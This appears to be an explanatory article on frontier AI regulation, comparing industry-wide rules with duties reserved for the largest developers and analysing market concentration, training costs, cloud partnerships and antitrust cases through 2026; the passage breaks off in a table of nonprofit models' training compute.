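# Market concentration in frontier AI and the choice between regulating the whole industry and regulating only the largest developers

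## What do "industry-wide" and "largest firms only" mean in AI regulation?

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, proposed laws and official agreements that place duties on the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Few companies build such systems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten. Governments that want to regulate these companies make two separate choices. The first is whether to bind one company, through its charter or through conditions that an official sets for it alone, or to set a standard for every competitor. If they set a standard for every competitor, the second choice is whether to give all of them the same duties or keep some duties for the largest. "Industry-wide" means that the standard covers every competitor rather than one company, and "largest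 firms only" means that certain duties apply only to the largest of them. A single statute can therefore be industry-wide and still place no duties on most companies in the industry.

Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can then power many different applications. Legal vocabulary is less settled. A 2023 US executive order used "dual-use foundation models" and the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", but these terms are not synonymous, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. The word "frontier" also has two senses, which Toner and Fist distinguished after a series of expert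 workshops in 2023. It can mean the current cutting edge, which models leave as better ones appear, or it can mean every model above a fixed level of risk, however old.

### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer is a company or other organisation that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides this work into several stages. Staff first collect and clean large amounts of text, images and other data. The model then learns general patterns from that data in pre-training, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and the developer alternates it with tests until the model meets the specification. Engineers combine the finished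 model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content, to make a usable system. After release, they monitor its performance and update it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Developers release models in two main ways. They can keep the trained parameters, called weights, on their own computers and sell access through a website or programming interface, which lets them monitor users and withdraw the service. Or they can publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. A developer may also use a model only inside the company, where outsiders know least about it.

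Most definitions of a "frontier" developer refer to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This total is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations (FLOP) per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. To reach 10^26 operations, a figure that recurs in American legislation, a developer would need about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 50,000 such chips running at full speed for between ten and eleven weeks. Because the cost of chips grows with the number of operations, a training compute threshold is also roughly a spending threshold. Toner and Fist considered this an advantage because it automatically exempts smaller developers.

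A model's total training compute depends on whether post-training is included. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because post-training usually adds about 1 percent and other companies repeat it many times on the same model. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited industry observers who put post-training at 10 to 20 percent of the total. With a share that large, the counting rule can decide whether a developer is covered. For example, a developer that uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations for pre-training and 0.15 × 10^26 for post-training would exceed a threshold of 10^26 only if both count.

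### One company or every competitor

Firm-specific governance means rules that bind one company, whether in its charter, its own safety policy, or conditions that a regulator sets for it. OpenAI, for example, began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. In 2024 it proposed to move its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Delaware's Attorney General reviewed the plan because her office represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. After about a year, she decided not to object in exchange for commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under these commitments, the new company's directors may consider only the mission, and no financial interest, on safety and security questions. A safety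 committee of the nonprofit can also halt a model's release even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it. OpenAI's parallel agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) records that the restriction on directors is in the company's certificate of incorporation.

These substantial constraints apply only to OpenAI and the companies it controls. The directors of a rival with an equally capable model could still weigh profit against safety. If that rival had never been a nonprofit, the Attorney General could not extend the terms to it by the same route, because her authority here came from OpenAI's legal form, not its models' capabilities. Voluntary safety policies also cover only the company that writes them. Twelve companies published or updated their own in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

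An industry-wide standard binds every competitor engaged in the same activity. It is usually a statute or regulation, though other bodies can issue one. A proposal in Lawfare would create a self-regulatory organisation for AI, a body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. Its rules would have the force of law and bind all frontier developers. The distinction is common outside AI. The FTC, the American agency for competition and consumer protection, can seek an injunction or restitution against a particular wrongdoer, and can also issue trade regulation rules that define unfair practices in general.

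### Every size or only the largest

After choosing a general standard, legislators must still decide how much its duties should vary with a developer's size. A uniform rule gives every developer the same duties. A size threshold is a level of training compute, revenue or spending above which a duty applies. Tiered obligations grow as a developer passes successive thresholds.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is a tiered law. Its text, available in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains no company names. It defines a "frontier developer" by training compute and a "large frontier developer" by both training compute and revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state,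 normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Such a law applies to anyone who meets its definition, but the legislators knew roughly who would. They declared that they wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, describes the definitions as a way to target a "select set of developers". The law still differs from a rule for one company, because a newcomer that crosses the threshold takes on the duties without any new negotiation, and a company whose revenue falls below it loses the extra duties. This would be true even if the legislature set the threshold so high that only one company currently exceeded it.

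### Three developers under four rules

Suppose three developers, a giant, a start-up and a laboratory, have each released a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The giant has annual revenue of $60 billion and sells access to its model. The start-up also sells access and has annual revenue of $300 million. The laboratory has no revenue, is funded by donations and publishes its model's weights. The table shows how each is treated under the giant's own charter and under three possible statutes, using California's size threshold of $500 million in revenue.

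| Rule | Giant | Start-up | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The giant's charter puts safety before profit | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Uniform rule: every developer publishes a risk framework and a model report | Both duties | Both duties | Both duties |
| Threshold rule: the same duties, but only above $500 million in revenue | Both duties | No duty | No duty |
| Tiered rule: a model report from all, a risk framework above $500 million | Both duties | Model report | Model report |

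The charter and the threshold rule apply to the same single company, so the two contrasts are easy to confuse, but their effects differ when circumstances change. If the start-up's revenue doubles to $600 million, the threshold rule applies to it from the following year, but the giant's charter still does not. If the giant's owners amend the charter, they change the company's promise without changing the statute.

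California counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. If the giant bought a controlling stake in the start-up, the start-up would become a large developer even if its product and staff stayed the same. The laboratory would also become one if a trading firm with $2 billion in revenue controlled it, but not if a donor gave it money without controlling it. Publishing weights instead of selling access makes no difference under the California act, because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for copying or modification.

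The result also depends on what the threshold measures. A threshold of 10^26 operations with no revenue test would cover all three developers. A threshold based on annual spending might cover the laboratory, which earns nothing but could still spend a great deal of its donors' money.

Lawyers sort these rules by what sets them off:

- A model-based rule applies because of a property of the model, such as the training compute behind it.
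- A use-based rule applies because of what somebody does with a system, such as screening job applicants, and so can bind a bank or an employer that has never trained a model.
- An entity-based rule applies because of a characteristic of the company, such as its revenue or its research budget.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer entity-based triggers, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development, while Heim and Koessler prefer training compute as a first filter. California's act uses a compute threshold for its lower tier and adds a revenue threshold for its upper tier.

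### Why regulators draw a line at all

The fullest official account of this question is the report that California's governor requested in September 2024 and that SB 53 cites in its findings. In it, Bommasani and colleagues start from the principle that duties should be proportionate to risk and that the organisations bearing them should have the means to comply. A threshold serves this principle by sparing some organisations a burden, as when American labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from record-keeping duties. It also focuses a regulator's attention, as when the Federal Reserve more closely supervises US banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

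Most risks vary continuously, but a legal duty either applies or does not. A model trained with 0.99 × 10^26 operations and one trained with 1.01 × 10^26 differ by about 2 percent in compute and probably by very little in what they can do, yet a threshold of 10^26 puts their developers in different legal positions. Moving the threshold only changes which pair of models it separates. A legislature could avoid numbers and impose duties on developers of "dangerous" models, but a developer would then have to resolve a scientific dispute before it knew whether the law applied.

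Legislators therefore use a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of the risk they care about. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish four kinds of proxy and find a precedent for each outside AI.

| Kind of threshold | Example in AI | Precedent in other law | When a developer can know the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | US workplaces with at most 10 employees need not keep certain injury logs | At any time |
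| Cost-level | Training compute | US plants need a permit above 100 or 250 tons of pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant | By estimate, before training |
| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training |
| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

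By default, the report advises choosing a threshold that fits the law's purpose: headcount or revenue to shelter start-ups, test results to prevent misuse of a particular capability, and number of users to guard against wide disruption. Practical concerns then favour thresholds that officials can measure. A developer cannot reasonably follow rules about its training data if it learns only after release that the rules applied. People also have to agree on how to measure the quantity, and someone other than the developer should be able to check it. In support of outside checks, the report cites an earlier AI rule in New York, under which regulated organisations decided for themselves whether they were covered and few complied.

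These requirements conflict, because the quantities closest to harm become known last. A large developer can estimate its training compute before it starts, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure. The number of people who depend on the model is known only after release, and the developer may never learn it, since it cannot see what people do with weights they have downloaded. Compute has become the usual choice for this reason, although it is a poor guide to risk because it takes no account of how widely people use a model or for what. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that legislators should not rely on compute alone and that it may work best as an easy first screen before closer examination. They are more sceptical of ordinary measures of company size such as headcount, by which OpenAI and Anthropic look small and a large manufacturer that is only trying out AI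 looks important.

If a threshold is measurable, developers can stay just below it to avoid regulation. Toner and Fist recall that when US law required financial institutions to report transactions above $10,000, many customers split large payments into smaller ones. Developers would have a similar incentive to count compute in creative ways, and the incentive would be stronger if the duties above the threshold were heavier. Technical change can also make a threshold obsolete even if nobody evades it, so Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to provide for replacing the metric as well as the number. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the act's definitions. The Department must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders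 can verify the answer, but only the legislature can change the definitions.

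## How concentrated is frontier AI development, and why?

The number of companies a size threshold covers depends on how evenly companies in the industry share revenue and computing power. Few companies develop frontier AI by any count, but the industry's concentration varies greatly with the measure. Nvidia dominates chip sales and a handful of developers earn most of the revenue, but no company has had the most capable model for long.

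### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, they square each company's market share in percent and add up the squares. If four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring gives extra weight to large companies, so the company with 40 percent of the market accounts for more than half of the index. A monopoly has an HHI of 100², or 10,000.

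American competition agencies use the HHI to decide which mergers to scrutinize. When they first adopted it in their 1982 guidelines, they classed markets above 1,800 as "highly concentrated", according to the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. They raised the threshold to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). They now presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The Biden administration wrote the 2023 guidelines, and its successor has kept them to provide stability, according to Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines*.

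When two companies merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their shares. A merger of the two smallest companies in the example would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 and bring the index to 3,400, so the agencies would presume the merger illegal. A high HHI is not an offence in itself, and a market can reach one without any merger.

If all companies in a market are the same size, the HHI is 10,000 divided by their number. Five equal companies give 2,000, the lowest possible figure for a market of five, so any market with five or fewer sellers is highly concentrated under the current guidelines. Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate of five to ten frontier developers in the United States is close to that number. Ten equal developers would give an HHI of only 1,000, but frontier developers are far from equal in size.

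### One industry, several markets

An HHI is meaningful only for a particular market, and there are several possible markets here. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, give shares of total spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. OpenAI had 39 percent, Microsoft 30 percent and Google 7 percent, with smaller sellers dividing the rest. These shares give an HHI of at least 2,470. Because Microsoft's AI products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, Korinek and Vipra also combine the two companies' shares. Their combined 69 percent raises the HHI to at least 4,810.

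More recent revenue figures exist for two developers. OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an article in the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors that relays accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.59 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), a Financial Express article on Anthropic's disclosures before its first public share sale. If these two were the whole market, their shares would be 74 and 26 percent and the HHI would be about 6,150.

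They are not the whole market, but the conclusion holds even if other developers earned a lot. To bring the HHI down to 1,800, other developers would have needed about $15 billion in revenue, more than OpenAI earned, spread across many small sellers. If one large company such as Google had earned most of it, the HHI would have stayed above 1,800.

In a narrower market, businesses pay for access to models for their own software and staff. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of this spending, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. These shares give an HHI of at least 2,770. Anthropic leads this market despite trailing far behind in total revenue because the estimate excludes consumers' ChatGPT subscriptions.

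Market shares are harder to calculate by number of users. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, and Google reported 650 million monthly users of its Gemini app in the same month. These figures are not directly comparable, because a monthly count includes many people who use an app too rarely to appear in a weekly count. Someone who uses both products is also counted twice, and most users pay nothing. Korinek and Vipra observed in 2024 that OpenAI had a significant lead in users. That was probably still true a year later, but the two companies' figures are not enough to calculate an exact HHI.

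| Market | Shares in percent | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on generative AI, end of 2023 | OpenAI 39, Microsoft 30, Google 7 | At least 2,470 |
| The same, with OpenAI and Microsoft as one seller | OpenAI and Microsoft 69, Google 7 | At least 4,810 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone, 2025 | OpenAI 74, Anthropic 26 | About 6,150 |
| Business spending on model access, end of 2025 | Anthropic 40, OpenAI 27, Google 21 | At least 2,770 |
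| Graphics chips for data centres, early 2024 | Nvidia 98 | At least 9,604 |

Every row is above 1,800. The figure for chips comes from a bank's estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite, and it covers only graphics processing units, the type Nvidia makes. Google designs a different type of AI chip, so a market for all AI chips would be less concentrated. In 2026 Nvidia still had the largest share of that wider market but competed with AMD and with chips that Google and Broadcom design together, according to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

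The concentration of computing capacity also depends on whether one counts its owners or its users. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Much of this money will go to cloud companies, which own data centres and rent out computing power. OpenAI depended even more on a single supplier in 2025. Payments to Microsoft made up about 81 percent of its cost of revenue and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Counting by user would credit this capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic rather than to its owners, Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

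### Changes in the capability lead

Frontier AI looks less concentrated when measured by benchmark results. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI systems, found that the lead in capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. The leading models also had similar scores. In November 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic held the top four places in a public ranking in which users choose between two models' answers. Korinek and Vipra calculate from the scores that users would prefer OpenAI's model to Google's in about 55 percent of comparisons and to Anthropic's in about 58 percent, where 50 percent would mean that neither model had an advantage.

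These findings are compatible with a high HHI, because the index measures how companies divide sales, not how often they change places. Two companies that split a market equally would give an HHI of 5,000 even if they overtook each other every month. Frequent changes suggest that the leader is under pressure to keep improving, since its customers will soon have a better alternative. A rule that applied only to the company with the best model would have switched to a different company 17 times in 28 months, while the companies with the most revenue and computing power changed much less.

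### Why the cost of training favours a few large developers

Korinek and Vipra start their explanation of the pressure towards concentration with costs. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each area of use, and a low variable cost each time someone uses it.

Suppose that training costs $1 billion and serving a million tokens costs $1. The average cost of a million tokens is then:

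average cost = $1 + ($1 billion ÷ millions of tokens served)

If two developers each spend $1 billion to train identical models and $1 to serve each million tokens, the one that serves more tokens has a lower average cost. For a developer that serves 10^15 tokens, training adds $1 per million, for an average of $2. For one that serves 10^14 tokens, training adds $10 per million, for an average of $11. Because of these economies of scale, at a price of $5 per million tokens the larger developer would make a profit of $3 billion and the smaller one would lose $600 million. A legal duty that cost both developers the same amount would be another fixed cost, so it would also raise the smaller developer's average cost by more.

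Economies of scope add to this advantage. One foundation model can edit text, plan holidays and find errors in software, so a developer can spread the same training cost over many industries. In the example, a developer with ten lines of business, each using 10^14 tokens, reaches the average cost of $2, excluding the cost of adapting the model. A specialist that trained its own model for one of those industries would have an average cost of $11. The specialist could avoid this by buying access to a frontier developer's model, but it would then be a customer rather than a competitor.

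The fixed cost has also grown quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and a finding that spending on computing for frontier systems roughly tripled each year. Suppose customers across the whole market pay $10 billion more than it costs to serve them. That would cover one $1 billion training run for each of ten developers. If the cost of a run tripled the next year and sales didn't grow, it would cover only three developers. If sales never caught up, the market would approach a natural monopoly, which one company can supply more cheaply than several. But better models also attract more customers and uses, and in 2024 Korinek and Vipra did not know whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

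### Scarce data and talent

Money alone does not guarantee a newcomer the other inputs. Developers have already used much of the high-quality text on the public internet, and many publishers now block the programs that collect it. Korinek and Vipra cite a study in which 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's program. This makes private data more valuable and favours companies that already have it, such as Google with YouTube and Meta with Facebook. Developers can partly replace missing data with model-generated text, but producing it takes computing power, which is also scarce.

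Experienced researchers are scarce because training them takes years. They prefer to work where they will have large amounts of computing power and talented colleagues, and the leading companies can offer both. A newcomer usually has to hire from those companies and pay a premium. The shortage may last because universities are losing the people who would teach the next generation. In 2004, 21 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry, and by 2022 the share was 73 percent.

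### Tipping

A market tips when one company's advantage reinforces itself until the others cannot catch up. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s. Many of those markets began with a pioneer, then attracted numerous competitors that each hoped to be a survivor. The competitors lost money for years, until only one or two companies remained and could charge high prices. On this account, a crowded and unprofitable market can later become concentrated.

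AI lacks one of the main forces that led single companies to dominate platform markets. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, but a user of ChatGPT gains little directly from other users. Developers can learn from their customers' conversations, but Korinek and Vipra do not consider these the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed theoretically that companies that are behind can catch up if each additional piece of data is worth sufficiently less than the last. Habit is a stronger obstacle to newcomers, because people tend to keep using a service they know.

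Korinek and Vipra add a cause of concentration that platforms did not have. A developer can use its best model to write code and help with research for the next one. If this speeds up its work enough, a small lead grows until other developers cannot compete. The effect would be weaker if each improvement were harder to make than the previous one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes AI that improves AI as Anthropic's core plan and reports the company's claim that it will lose to rivals without it.

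The 17 changes of leader up to June 2026 are evidence against a strong effect so far, since a self-reinforcing lead should not keep disappearing. This evidence is limited because such rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. A company could have a growing lead in the models it uses internally without anyone outside knowing.

### Vertical integration

Vertical integration joins companies at different stages of production, such as a chip maker and a model developer. Korinek and Vipra argue that it can spread market power from one stage to another. A cloud company that owns part of a developer could charge the developer's competitors more for computing or give them less of it. A company that sells office software could build its own model into the software and make other models hard to access. Exclusive contracts can have similar effects without a change of ownership.

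Integration can also help customers. If a chip maker and a developer each add a profit margin, the customer pays both, and a combined company may find it profitable to charge only one. A developer that designs its own chips can also fit them to its models, as Google does. The net effect depends on how much choice other developers and customers still have.

### Competition in 2024 and in 2026

Korinek and Vipra give evidence against their own concern about market concentration. The first draft of their paper, from September 2023, described GPT-4 as having a large technical lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outranked the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had risen to third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered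 the cost of serving customers.

If two companies sell the same product, each can take the other's customers by charging slightly less, so prices fall until they equal the cost of producing one more unit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. In the earlier example, the price would fall to $1 per million tokens and neither developer would recover any of its $1 billion. Investors can cover such losses for a while, but eventually some developers must leave, merge or offer something the others do not.

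Anthropic's accounts allow a test of whether prices were still this low in 2026. The table combines figures from Financial Express and The Tech Portal with OpenAI figures relayed by Cape Fear Advisors.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
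| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion |

These are losses from running the business. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, gives a much larger net loss of $80.7 billion in its headline, but most of that loss is an accounting charge that grew because investors valued the company more highly.

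Anthropic's prices are no longer close to the cost of serving its customers. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of its revenue, according to The Indian Express in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A year earlier, the share was 201 percent. Even if all of the $8.95 billion had gone to serving customers, revenue would have been 1.8 times that cost. Some of the computing power was used to train models, so the true margin over serving cost was probably larger.

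But its prices were close to its average cost, which includes research, training and staff. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss in the third. One would expect this if competition were strong enough to prevent large profits but too weak to push prices down to $1 in the example. The loss might also be a choice, since a company growing this fast can spend its current income on developing future models. Either way, one company's accounts cannot show what the others charge or earn.

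The same accounts offer evidence on whether the number of developers the market can support is falling each year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its largest cost, computing, was a little less than four times as high. That difference in growth leaves room for more developers. The difference may not last, because four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would total about $67.8 billion, slightly less than the $69.8 billion that Anthropic must pay within a year under its existing commitments.

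OpenAI has also lost ground. At the end of 2023, Anthropic's sales were so small that Korinek and Vipra do not list it separately in their figures. In 2025 it earned about 35 percent as much as OpenAI. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, which makes it easier to divide work between several suppliers than a flat subscription does. Its growth has moved the market from one leader towards two, but the market is still highly concentrated.

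How hard it is to enter the market depends on the level at which a newcomer wants to compete. The 16 developers in 2024 had passed a model from March 2023, and a fixed target becomes cheaper to reach as chips and methods improve. Newcomers can also adapt open-weight models without paying to train them, although these models trail the frontier. Staying at the frontier takes much more money. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now includes xAI, raised $75 billion in a share sale in June 2026. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in November, partly through a private sale of shares to chip and cloud companies. Korinek and Vipra had called the frontier open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", but by 2026 few companies could afford those amounts.

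Some start-ups have given up trying to compete alone. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google did the same with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra attribute these deals to the rising cost of competing and call them "acquisitions-by-proxy", because the buyer obtains the people and technology without formally buying the company.

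### Partnerships with cloud and chip companies

The largest technology companies have provided much of the money that frontier developers need. Anthropic is an example of how closely investment and supply can be connected. The figures below come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), except Microsoft's investment, which The Tech Portal reports.

| Partner | Investment in Anthropic | Anthropic's spending commitment to the partner |
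|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $13 billion, with up to $20 billion more agreed | At least $110 billion |
| Google | Up to $40 billion committed | About $114.5 billion |
| Microsoft | Part of a $26 billion private share sale to six companies | $44.9 billion |

The other buyers in the private sale were Google's parent company, Alphabet, and four companies that design or manufacture chips: Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC. Google supplies Anthropic, owns shares in it and competes with it in models. If a customer moves from Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude, Google loses a sale but recovers part of the loss through its shares and its cloud business. This could give it less reason to compete for that customer. The HHI is calculated as if Google and Anthropic had no such ties. Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1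 IPO Filing* (2026).

The FTC began an inquiry into three of these partnerships in January 2024: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff published their findings a year later. In return for their money, the cloud companies had received shares or a part of the developers' revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted, a degree of control or exclusivity. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff identified three possible harms:

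- Other developers might find it harder to obtain computing power and engineers.
- The developers in the partnerships might find it costly to change to another cloud company.
- The cloud companies might learn technical and commercial secrets that their competitors could not obtain.

The report described possible effects and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) raised similar concerns after studying the market as a whole. In a 2024 update that Korinek and Vipra summarise, it warned that companies that control critical inputs might restrict access to them, that companies already strong in consumer or business markets might distort competition in models, and that partnerships might extend existing market power. It found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon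 and Nvidia.

Despite its general concerns, the CMA did not stop the main partnerships. It decided in 2024 that it could not investigate Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic under its merger powers, and in March 2025 that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In the Amazon case, one reason was that Anthropic's UK revenue did not exceed £70 million, the legal threshold at the time. Microsoft had considerable influence over OpenAI, but the CMA did not think Microsoft had gained control. Merger law thus has its own size thresholds, and a developer with low revenue can fall below them even when investors value it at billions.

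### Cases that are still open

In August 2025, Musk's companies X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. They argue that Apple's arrangement to build ChatGPT into its devices was exclusive and shut out competing chatbots such as xAI's Grok. This is a claim about vertical integration by contract, since Apple controls access to hundreds of millions of potential customers. In May 2026, a California jury rejected Musk's separate lawsuit over OpenAI's change to a for-profit business because he had filed it too late.

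Apple is no longer a defendant because Musk's companies resolved their claims against it in September 2026 (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). The court has refused to let OpenAI see the confidential terms (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). OpenAI has asked the judge to decide the remaining claims in its favour without a trial, arguing that the arrangement is not exclusive. Musk's companies replied in October that this is a factual question for a jury (Koenig, 2026, *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case*). Unless the judge grants OpenAI's request, a jury trial of three or four days will begin on 15 March 2027 (Infobae, 2026, *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk*).

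The other dispute is about open-weight models. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download models, for about $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site and have shared at least 3 million models there, according to Nvidia figures in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. NDTV reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Nvidia could, for example, make models that run on its own chips easier to find or use. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised to keep the site open to all kinds of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*.

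Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department has not sued to stop it, and the department's questions do not imply that Nvidia has done anything wrong. The questions are part of a longer investigation of the company that began under President Biden. Officials have also explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and its processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. If so, Nvidia used its strength in one market to gain sales in others, the danger that Korinek and Vipra associate with vertical integration.

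In a third case, a proposed class action in California, AI users claim that SpaceXAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google violated competition law by working together to slow AI development, as Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. The judge refused in November 2026 to separate SpaceXAI from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, but this procedural ruling did not decide whether the cooperation was illegal. Developers can agree on a slower pace more easily when there are only a few of them, but their agreement could then leave customers with few alternatives, even if its purpose was safety.

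## Why are most AI developers for-profit companies?

All ten leading developers in the table are for-profit companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, and the other eight have ordinary commercial forms.

| Developer | Legal form | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, Delaware | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all directors |
| Anthropic | Listed public benefit corporation, Delaware | Seven founders hold 50.1% of general votes; a trust elects most directors |
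| Google | Part of Alphabet, a listed corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most votes |
| Meta | Listed corporation | Mark Zuckerberg holds most votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed corporation | Elon Musk |
| Microsoft | Listed corporation | No controlling owner |
| Amazon | Listed corporation | No controlling owner |
| Mistral | Private French company | Its founders and outside investors |
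| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng |
| Alibaba | Listed company, Cayman Islands | A partnership of senior managers nominates most directors |

The ten developers differ more in who controls them than in legal form. At several, the founders have kept control after selling most of the shares, and only OpenAI is controlled by a nonprofit. None belongs to a government. In AP's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), the Columbia law professor Dorothy Lund says it is odd that corporations run by people like Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, are developing such an important technology without any government-led programme.

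### Nonprofit and public developers

Some nonprofit and public bodies do train foundation models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, makes the Olmo models. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who met online and later became a nonprofit research institute. Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025.

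Training compute gives a rough idea of how far these models are from the frontier. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, that the model reads. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24, operations.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Fraction of 10^26 |
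|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | 20 billion | 0.47 trillion | 5.6 × 10^22 | 1/1,800 |
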